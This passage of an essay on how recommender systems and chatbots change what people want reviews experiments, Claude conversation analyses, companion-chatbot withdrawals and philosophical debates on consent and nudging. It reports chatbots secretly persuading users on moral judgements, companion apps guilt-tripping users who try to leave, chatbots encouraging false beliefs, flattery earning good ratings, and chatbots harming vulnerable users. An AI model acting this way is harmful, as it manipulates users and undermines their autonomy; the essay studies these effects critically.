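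Kanwal and Tran let a system try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints, rather than giving every outlook a veto. One constraint caps how far the system may shift the person's preferences. Another requires that the person can endorse what happened to them, judged by their final preferences. Taken alone, the endorsement constraint would have the same weakness as final reward, since Bob endorses his conversion once it has happened. The cap and a rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate would have to stop the system from converting him. The paper sketches the mathematics but leaves open how to measure most of these quantities, so nobody can yet tell whether the constraints would allow more useful help than ParetoUD does.

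Other recent models don't assume that people simply absorb what a system shows them. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 (against a proposal) to 1 (in favour of it). A user with opinion x who clicks on everything ends up at ηx + (1 − η)u, where u is the opinion the feed promotes and η is the weight of the user's own opinion. If a user at −1 gets a feed at 1, and η is a quarter, they end up at −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, mildly in favour of the proposal. If they then gradually cut down on the feed, their opinion drifts back to −1. People who notice what a feed is doing can therefore undo some of its influence, which is easier when the feed has pushed an opinion on them than when it has hidden a subject from them.

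*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a recommender that rarely shows someone a topic also collects little information about whether they would like it. Developers trying to estimate a prevented preference would therefore have the least data where the system has done the most to prevent it.

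## Evidence that feeds and chatbots change what people want

Bob and Derek change because the researchers who invented them gave them rules for changing. Real users may be harder to change. To find out whether a feed or chatbot changes what people want, researchers have to separate several things that can change at once.

Suppose a recommender fills Mara's feed with horse racing, and a month later she is watching a lot of it. She may be watching more only because the feed offers more. Her beliefs may have changed; for example, she may now think a bet costs less than she used to. Or she may now want to go to the races, and would look for racing even if the feed stopped showing it. Platforms record her clicks, but clicks don't distinguish between these possibilities, and people often click on things they wish they didn't want. To learn what Mara believes or wants, someone usually has to ask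 her, or watch what she does when the feed no longer determines what she sees.

### Why a missing interest leaves no record

If a feed creates an interest in racing, Mara's history at least shows a change, with no racing videos in March and dozens in May, but if it prevents the interest, her history looks like that of someone who would have found racing dull. As with the betting filter, prevention can be detected only by comparing groups.

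Suppose a platform hides betting content from 1,000 randomly chosen users and leaves it in the feeds of another 1,000. A year later, 30 people in the first group want to bet, compared with 80 in the second. Because users were assigned to the groups at random, the filter probably explains most of the gap. The difference of 50 is a net figure, since the filter may have kept 60 people from wanting to bet and made 10 others want to out of curiosity about what was hidden.

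Such a trial can still mislead. Platforms usually train one recommender on everybody's data, so one group's behavior can affect what the other group sees, which makes the groups more alike. Comparing clicks while the filter is on also reveals little, because people can't click on what they can't see. A better test would offer both groups the same choices at the end of the year and also ask them what they want. If the filtered users still chose betting less often, the filter would have changed more than what they saw.

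### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the platform offers a typical user each day. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 who got the ordinary feed.

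The campaign backfired. During that week, people in the boosted group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of them had received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Among people who received one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that night-time use rose by 93%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single video of under thirty seconds, and the estimate assumes that the boost affected only the people it reached. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The increase in total use fell to about 1% after the campaign and disappeared after the sixth week. Time spent watching live broadcasts, which the boosted feed doesn't supply, did not change.

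The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. It therefore had little data on how they reacted to that content, and it kept showing them little of it until the reminders produced new reactions. It then rearranged the whole feed.

If so, the recommender changed, but the users may not have. One way to check is to compare each category's share of the videos the feed offered with its share of the videos people played. The figures below cover the eight weeks after the campaign and are relative to the control group.

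| Category | Change in share of videos offered | Change in share of videos played |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +4.3% |
| Anime | +2.5% | +2.5% |
| Sports | +1.3% | +1.8% |
| Cars | −1.8% | −1.9% |
| Books | −2.4% | −2.4% |
| Technology | −0.2% (could be chance) | −1.6% |

The changes are small, with games rising from 3.92% to about 4.07% of the videos offered. In most of these categories, what people played changed about as much as what the feed offered, as we would expect if their tastes had stayed the same. Technology is an exception. People played less of it even though the feed offered about as much as before.

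In almost every category, people also became slightly more likely to play the videos the feed offered. If the reminders had made them like celebrities more, this increase should have been largest in the categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, but the researchers found no clear sign of that. They think the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category. They can't rule out that friendly celebrities made people fonder of the app in general, though live viewing didn't change, which is evidence against this. They report that the feed changed most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, which would fit their explanation, but the differences between people with more and less past exposure were small enough to be chance.

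The experiment therefore shows that exposure and use changed, but doesn't establish that users' tastes did. Nobody asked the users what they wanted, and people who stay up watching may wish they had gone to bed.

The control group is more informative about prevention. Its members kept the ordinary feed and played fewer game videos than they probably would have with a slightly different one. We couldn't have learned this from any single user's history. We still can't tell whether these people had no interest in games or already had one that the feed wasn't serving.

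### Changing the order of political posts

Other experiments have asked people questions as well as counting what they watch. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of ranking social media posts against the platforms' own rankings. The analysis covered 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension that could reorder posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. They were randomly assigned to one of the five rankings or to a control group. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

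Two of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added stories from 95 news organisations.

The researchers mainly measured polarisation by how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other one, and how comfortable they would be with friends from the other side. With the five rankings taken together, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the 49th percentile. The gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

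Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X.

One modest result among ten main outcomes could be luck, but the estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, and a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar drop of 2.1 points. According to Stray and colleagues, other large experiments, by researchers working with Meta, found no effect on polarisation from showing posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources. The new study may have underestimated its effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their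 phones.

This is better evidence of a change in people than the sleep campaign provides, because it comes from people's own reports. Being more comfortable with a friend from the other party is close to a preference. But the researchers didn't ask people what they would now like to read or do. They also ran their last survey while the rearranged feeds were still running, so the results don't show whether any change would outlast the feeds.

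The ranking that added news comes closest to a test of prevention. For months, news made up as much as 15% of these users' feeds, which would have given an interest in news a chance to form if ordinary feeds had been preventing it. The users became slightly less polarised, but they knew no more about current events than the control group and reported worse experiences. These results give little sign that ordinary feeds had been preventing an interest in news, but they aren't a direct test, since someone can become interested in politics without doing better on a quiz.

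### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can argue with one person about one thing, so its effects may be easier to detect. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same behaviour again. Forty-seven rated the behaviours a third time about two weeks later.

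In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, raising points such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to put matters right, and for strictness if the rating was below 5, raising points such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four, a chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs.

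| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The push for strictness moved people by 1.25 points straight away, and the push for leniency moved the same people by 0.39. The figures for strictness come from only 26 people because the other 21 who returned had not rated any of their four scenarios low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

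The design makes the later ratings hard to interpret. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway because they are partly due to chance. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the high and low ratings in the small-talk condition. These didn't change significantly over the five minutes, so drift probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. But by the two-week follow-up, the high ratings in the small-talk condition had fallen too, while those the chatbot had argued down had stayed roughly the same, so the gap between them had narrowed. The researchers say the chatbot's influence grew over the two weeks, but the change in ratings between the end of the session and the follow-up was not statistically significant in either direction.

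Small talk is also a weak comparison, because that group spent the five minutes thinking about pets instead of the manager. Some people might have softened or hardened their view just by thinking about the manager for five minutes, without anyone trying to persuade them. To isolate the effect of the persuasion, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that discussed the manager's behaviour without taking a side.

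They conclude that people did not notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it no more convincing than one that chats about cats. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds would have been better evidence.

The immediate effect seems real, but it may not be a change in values. A participant who always cared about fairness might come to think that the manager was under pressure from his family, and so judge him less harshly by the same standard. The researchers also chose scenarios that people in a pilot study found moderately immoral, which left room for ratings to move both ways. Participants' views about punishment changed much less consistently than their moral ratings. The study shows that a chatbot instructed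 to persuade can shift someone's judgement of a particular case, but a change in values should also affect how people judge cases that the chatbot never mentioned.

### Value judgements in ordinary conversations

Most chatbots aren't instructed to change anyone's moral ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, drawing on about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine programming, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,000 or so.

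The ratings covered three ways a conversation could lead someone away from their own view of things. The chatbot might encourage false beliefs, or the user might let it make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. In a severe case involving moral judgements, a user might repeatedly ask whether her partner is a bad person and accept the chatbot's confident yes each time. The researchers call these cases "potential" distortion because handing over a judgement doesn't prove that anyone's values have changed.

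About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort moral judgements or decisions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. In some of the conversations with signs of distorted actions, people had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it. The researchers found no case of distorted values in that week's conversations.

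That last result depends heavily on the definition. A case counted only if the user adopted a value because of the chatbot and later expressed regret or discomfort about it. Sharma and colleagues wanted to exclude what they call "genuine moral learning", in which someone thinks over a new view, makes it their own and is content with it. They treated "I've decided" as a sign of learning and "you convinced me" as a possible sign of distortion.

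The distinction is reasonable, because people do learn from conversations and not every change of mind is damage, but regret is a poor way to draw it. Bob was content once he had become a conspiracy theorist, so this test would not count his conversion as distortion. The more completely a chatbot changed someone's values, the less likely that person would be to complain. The test also misses any regret that users don't express in the same conversation, because the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. While developing the test for distorted values, they found no clear example to check it against, so it is uncertain how reliably it would recognise one. They acknowledge that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none.

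User ratings are no better as a test. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and also when they had apparently adopted a false belief. A company that trained its chatbot to earn such ratings could therefore encourage the problem.

The analysis has no comparison group, so it can't detect values or preferences that never formed. Someone who asks a chatbot for a verdict after every argument with her boyfriend may never work out what she wants from him. She wouldn't regret adopting the chatbot's values, because she had none of her own about the relationship to compare them with. The researchers' rating of how far people hand over their moral judgements might identify users at risk of this, but it can't show that any of them failed to form values or preferences of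 their own.

### How much evidence there is of narrowing

The usual worry about prevention is that feeds narrow people's lives and so keep them from forming interests they would otherwise have formed. There is little direct evidence for this. Neither the sleep campaign nor the political experiment measured it, and much of the research is about how varied people's consumption is rather than whether they form new interests.

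Findings conflict on whether recommendations increase or reduce variety. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with real users and reports that in some, recommendations led individuals to explore more but concentrated overall demand on fewer items. In others, people's choices became more alike or their listening became less varied.

Barlacchi and colleagues tried to explain the conflict with a simulation based on the shopping records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The adoption rate sets how often simulated users pick from the recommender's list instead of choosing independently. The recommender regularly retrains on their choices.

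Users who followed recommendations more often could end up with more varied consumption than those who followed them less often. But when the rate of following recommendations was held fixed, each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender the researchers tried, so they conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion.

That conclusion seems too quick when the question is prevention. The simulated users' consumption narrowed over time, but for some of them it narrowed less than it would have with less influence from the recommender. We need this comparison with weaker influence to judge whether a recommender prevented anything. The adoption rate mainly affected how varied consumption was at the start and had little effect on how it changed afterwards, so some of the decline may come from how the model simulates people's own choices. When simulated users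 choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, and another 40% are popular with everyone.

The simulated users also have no tastes in the ordinary sense. When they choose for themselves, an item's value depends on its popularity or rarity, their past shopping or listening, and chance. The simulation can show that a feedback loop may reduce variety, but it can't show that anyone lost an interest. The 2022 simulation of users on a circle did include tastes, but the way those tastes responded was an assumption built into the model.

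Even good field data on variety would only partly show whether feeds change what people want. Someone whose playlists contain only jazz may still want to hear folk music. And a feed designed to keep Mara from becoming interested in betting can succeed by hiding every mention of it, while still making her consumption more varied by introducing her to ten new hobbies.

A study could test for missing interests more directly by asking people about their hopes. The economists who studied village councils in West Bengal did this by comparing girls' ambitions in villages that the law had chosen at random. A platform that varies its feeds at random could ask users what they would like to learn, try or become, and see which answers are rarer in one group.

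## Companion chatbots: discouraging an attachment or ending one

It is hard to show that a feed kept someone from wanting something, but people who have grown fond of a chatbot say so at once when a company takes it away. Companies have ended such attachments repeatedly since 2023, and they and legislators now also try to keep new ones from forming. In each case, the desire is much the same, to keep talking to a particular artificial friend or partner.

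Companion chatbots are programs built for lasting emotional relationships. Replika, one of the best known, is advertised as "The AI companion who cares". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 Replika users. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher. The respondents came from Replika forums on Reddit, so they were probably keener than most users.

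### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Until February 2023, Replika's paying subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with their companions. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) quotes users who complained of unwelcome sexual advances, including a minor who said the chatbot continued even after they told it their age.

On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for all users, including adults outside Italy, whom the order did not cover. When users tried to start a scene, their companion replied, "let's change the subject".

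De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and posts that mentioned refunds from 3 to 321. The balance of positive and negative posts did not worsen in the same way in early 2022, or after a different update in June 2023. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. Forty described the total loss of a companion, even though the companion was still there and would talk about other things.

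On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, which included role-play. Like the British tobacco ban, this let existing users continue but denied newcomers the same option.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but many people used it as a companion. It was the default in OpenAI's ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. The replacement therefore ended many people's attachment to GPT-4o, and OpenAI hoped that GPT-5 would produce fewer unhealthy attachments.

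Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The company announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that newer models now let people adjust warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is of all ChatGPT users, including those who didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. Developers could still use a version of the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

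Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest, written by 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users objected mainly to having no choice. Sixteen of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The link may be partly verbal, since the language of being forced is already close to the language of rights.

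Wu's collection covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in about 1% they wanted compensation or some other specific remedy. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and has so far checked only part of its work. We can't tell from either study how typical the protesters were.

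*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that Replika's change produced more sadness, and more talk of having lost the companion altogether, than the switch to GPT-5 did. We would expect this if Replika's users were more likely to have come for a relationship.

### Whether notice or continued access helped

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company changed or closed a companion chatbot. For 19 of them, the researchers used software to detect signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, and used three unrelated Reddit communities to account for wider trends. In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% straight away, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the range of uncertainty for the second estimate includes no change.

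Practical help, such as letting users export their conversations or keep the old version for a while, seems to have mattered. Where companies offered no such help, the immediate rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger (plausible range 7% to 108%), though the difference shrank over the following two weeks. Advance notice made no clear difference on the first day, but signs of depression grew faster afterwards where notice had been poor. These are rough estimates from only 19 cases, and they describe what people posted, not their medical condition.

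De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment on the effect of continued access to a companion's old version. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn. The average was 51 if the update made the companion cold and distant, and 39 if users could also go back to the old version. It was 8 if the update changed nothing and there was no option to go back.

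GPT-4o's subscribers kept the model for six more months and then got two weeks' notice, but posting still peaked around the final retirement. The people who remained by then were probably the most attached, and they had seen a protest succeed. We can't tell how they would have reacted without the extra months.

Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that other users have created, tapered access for users under 18 by limiting them to two hours of conversation a day and then removing their open-ended chats altogether. Do and colleagues describe the case, but their analysis doesn't separate the effect of tapering from the effects of other differences between platforms.

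### Keeping minors from becoming attached

Character.AI announced its ban in October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and it took effect on 25 November. The ban may prevent an attachment for a girl who has never opened the app, but it ends one for a girl who has talked to the same character every night for a year. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a young user who could no longer use the app: "The app helped me manage my mental health". *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young people can easily sign up with a false age, so the ban may miss some of both groups.

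New York has regulated what chatbots do instead of who may use them. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) adds that the law also protects anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, can apply to general-purpose assistants, and lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. Some of the twelve concern obvious dangers, such as encouraging suicide. Others directly concern attachment, including simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). In September 2026, California instead required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and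 submit to an independent audit.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rules may keep an attachment from forming in children who get their first chatbot after that. But a child whose companion now says it misses her may find that January that it has stopped saying so, which is close to the cold update that De Freitas and colleagues asked people to imagine. Their participants were adults, so the numbers may not apply to children. Still, a company that changes such a companion overnight would be repeating much of what Replika did in 2023.

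Nobody can yet measure how New York's rules affect attachment, but there is some evidence about the design features such rules target. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One chatbot asked, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such messages kept people talking longer. Banning them should shorten some conversations, but someone who stays out of guilt has not necessarily become fonder of the chatbot. De Freitas also reports that ChatGPT users, unlike Replika users, felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they were asked about. Design may explain part of that difference, but people who want a companion are also more likely to choose Replika.

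### What the attachments are worth

Preventing these attachments can deprive people of benefits. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred with daily use over a week but did not build up. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. A teenager quoted in *What Parents Can See* (2026) discovered through a chatbot that "role-playing turns out to be something I'm really into", and another realised that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. Keeping a teenager from a companion can therefore also prevent other interests from forming.

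The same research describes a chatbot "therapist" that told its user they were worthless, one that gave a child ways to hide an eating disorder, and a teenager who left daily decisions to Character.AI. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a less dramatic danger. These relationships have no natural end, yet a company can discontinue the product at any time. Companions may also be a poor substitute for people. In one study that De Freitas discusses, texting daily with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than doing so with a randomly assigned student or other peer, although the human pairs had briefly met first.

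De Freitas concludes that the aim should be to remove features that exploit attachment rather than to prevent attachment. This fits the evidence better than a blanket ban, at least for adults. The benefits are mostly short-term and the long-term effects are unsettled, so an adult who knows how the product works and still values it has not obviously made a mistake. This is harder to say of a twelve-year-old, and parents can reasonably disagree about how much a child's open future depends on being free to try a companion.

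### How the cases compare

| Case | Who could object | Warning or say beforehand | What they stood to lose | Easing for existing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Users, at once | None | Role-play and, for some, the companion as they knew it | Earlier version back after seven weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users, at once | Almost none | A familiar companion or working partner | Back within days for subscribers |
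| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Users, from the announcement | Two weeks' notice; OpenAI says earlier complaints shaped newer models | The same | Newer models with adjustable warmth |
| Character.AI, existing users under 18 | Users, from the announcement | A few weeks' notice | Open-ended chats with their characters | Two-hour daily limit first |
| Minors who have never had a companion | They can oppose the rule, but not on behalf of an attachment they hold | Too young to vote on the law | Possible comfort, and possible harm | None needed |

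Existing users got GPT-4o back for six months because they complained. People don't campaign for a chatbot they might have come to love, so companies and legislators will hear many more objections to ending attachments than to preventing them. The teenagers who speak up for companions, for example, are mostly those who already have one or have just lost one. This makes it easier to restrict newcomers than existing users, whichever group has more at stake.

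### What a company owes the people it has attached

Lai argues that companies that deliberately give a chatbot a companion-like personality take on obligations about how the relationship ends. It seems to follow that they owe more to people who are already attached than to people who might have become attached. Replika promised to be "always here to listen and talk" and charged about $70 a year. Its users confided in it and built routines around it. People who never joined haven't relied on it, and they could hardly have said Replika wronged them if it had never offered role-play.

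A developer seems to owe existing users something because it created their attachment, and not only because they have more to lose. Suppose an app store removes a companion app and leaves its users no other way to reach it. They lose as much as if the developer had closed it. The store should take that harm into account, as anyone should, but it would be odd to expect the store, rather than the developer, to arrange farewells or export people's conversations. The developer is the one that invited people into the relationship and profited from it.

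How much it adds depends on what the company knew. OpenAI may not have intended anyone to fall in love with GPT-4o, but after August 2025 it knew that some people had, and it kept selling them access. Replika had less excuse in 2023. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes how its users had also grieved in December 2020, when an update wiped the history they had built up with their companions.

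A company can meet this kind of obligation without providing the companion forever. Someone who had given people Parfit's addictive drug could not decently cut off the supply suddenly, but could offer them a cure. Companies can similarly give notice, let users save their conversations, refund subscriptions and keep the old version running for a fixed time. If an attachment is harming someone, help in leaving would do them more good than another year of service. A duty to continue would also reward companies for making people love a product more, since that would make it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers users' resistance to a model's retirement a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its replacement. That is a good reason not to create such attachments, but a company still has obligations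 to people who already have them.

Companies also should not manipulate prospective users into an attachment, and should tell them before they sign up that the companion may change or disappear. These obligations are weaker than those to existing users, and meeting them would leave fewer people to compensate later.

Legislators are in a different position, because New York did not create any child's attachment to a chatbot. They can't assume they owe less to a lonely fifteen-year-old who would have found comfort in a companion chatbot merely because she never had one. They have to weigh what she might have gained against the harm the rule prevents. They also have to weigh, separately, the distress of a child whose companion changes in January.

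## Which methods of changing preferences are acceptable

A teacher who gives a pupil a love of poetry changes what the pupil wants, just as a company does when it gets someone attached to a chatbot, but few people object to the teacher. So outside influence alone can't make a method wrong. Economists argued over a version of this point long before people worried about chatbots.

### Wants that come from outside

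The economist Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, doubted that rich societies urgently need more goods when producers create many of the wants those goods satisfy. He thought "an admirable case can still be made" (quoted by Econlib) for satisfying wants with bizarre or even immoral origins. But he thought a want could be urgent only if it was "original with" the person who has it. Above all, the producer who satisfies the want must not have contrived it.

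Galbraith imagined demons that fill a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons", that is, whether to satisfy the wants or prevent them.

In *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’*, Hayek (1961) replied that hardly any wants are original in this sense. Perhaps only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote one. If a want mattered less because other people had caused it, literature would be nearly worthless, and a school that gave children a taste for it would be doing something suspect.

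Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to influence people's wants, but so do all its competitors, and neighbours influence them too. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could decide what its customers want.

That concession matters more for Mara than it did for shoppers in 1961. Competition protects people better against companies that prevent a preference from forming than against companies that create one, because if one company doesn't mention a pastime, another has a reason to advertise it. But Mara's assistant selects everything she sees on a screen, so no competitor can reach her there without its help. That removes the safeguard, although her friends can still tell her about the races.

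If wants have outside causes, so does the lack of them, and Mara's indifference to betting would be partly other people's doing even without a filter. Whether a method is acceptable might instead depend on her consent, her later approval, whether the method is open and leaves her able to reason, or how far and how fast it changes her.

### Asking first

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguished preferences about what to want from preferences about how one comes to want it. Consent can cover either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* suggests that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone should ask them before showing it. Film classification already similarly warns viewers about content before they watch.

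One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A feed of mushroom recipes that won him over would give him a preference he wants. A feed that hid such recipes because he never clicks on them would keep him disliking mushrooms, against his wishes. The paper counts this as a harm too, since it can trap people with preferences they would like to lose. He might still object to some methods of changing his preference, and could welcome recipes but refuse hypnosis even if both would make him love mushrooms equally.

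Consent to being overridden is harder to rely on when the person changes their mind. If Mara told the assistant last year to refuse her bets, and today she asks it to place one, the two requests conflict. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically defeat a strong ordinary preference, so the old instruction doesn't by itself determine what the assistant should do. She could have planned for this by agreeing that the assistant would place a bet only if she still wanted it the next day.

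With a filter, this conflict never comes up. Mara agrees to it at twenty-five and never asks for a bet, so she never contradicts her consent. But nothing prompts her to reconsider, and the filter could still be running when she is sixty. The assistant could ask her again every year, but asking can undo the prevention. If it asks, "Shall I go on keeping you from becoming interested in baccarat?", she learns that baccarat exists and that she might like it. Asking about gambling in general gives less away, but the assistant then learns less from her answer about any particular game. And nobody can consent item by item to everything a feed leaves out.

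The wording of a choice also matters. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for their preferences also helps form those preferences. They cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when researchers gave its survival rate than when they gave its death rate, though the odds were identical. Mara might agree to "protection from gambling companies" and reject "hiding some leisure activities from you", though both describe the same filter.

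*Solutions to preference manipulation* also acknowledges that a recommender required to respect people's meta-preferences could get around this requirement by changing those first. It could spend a month showing Mara flattering profiles of professional gamblers until she wished she were more daring, and then ask whether she would like to see some betting offers. Her consent would be real, but the recommender would have produced it. Requiring her consent to the first change as well would help only if the recommender had not already influenced her views about that change.

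### Approval afterwards

Consent beforehand is often impossible to get, so the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed looking at how people judge a nudge afterwards. On their test, a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew explains the test, an official can work out, without having to ask them, what people would say if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. The official also has to consider whether people would be glad to have been nudged, not only whether they would be glad of the result. Otherwise, the test would not account for people who would rather make their own mistakes.

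Removing irrational habits requires a view about which habits are irrational. Suppose a worker pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. She cares so little about her life after retirement that she would rather have the £60 now. An official who regards her attitude as irrational and corrects for it will approve of the nudge, but one who regards it as the worker's own business may not.

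Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes nudges that help people get what they already want, nudges that help people with a self-control problem, and nudges that produce the preference by which people later judge the nudge. Reminding Mara of a savings goal she has set herself is the first kind. Delaying her bets might be the second, if she is trying to give up betting. In both cases, a wish she already had supports what the assistant does. The third kind is harder to justify. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's admission that people may end up happy and grateful "even if they did not want to be nudged in advance".

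Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test gives no single answer about transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. This would be true of Pettigrew's man who would now rather stay childless. If he adopts, he will come to prefer parenthood, and if he doesn't, he will still prefer being childless, so he will approve of whichever outcome the government brings about.

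Later approval can also be sincere and lasting but still be a bad reason to act. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she conceived now, she would come to love that child, wouldn't wish for a different one, and would be glad she hadn't waited. Her later gladness doesn't give her a reason to conceive now.

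An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. This rules out nudging the man who now prefers to be childless, but it fails in another of Pettigrew's cases:

| When he judges | Value of staying childless | Value of becoming a parent |
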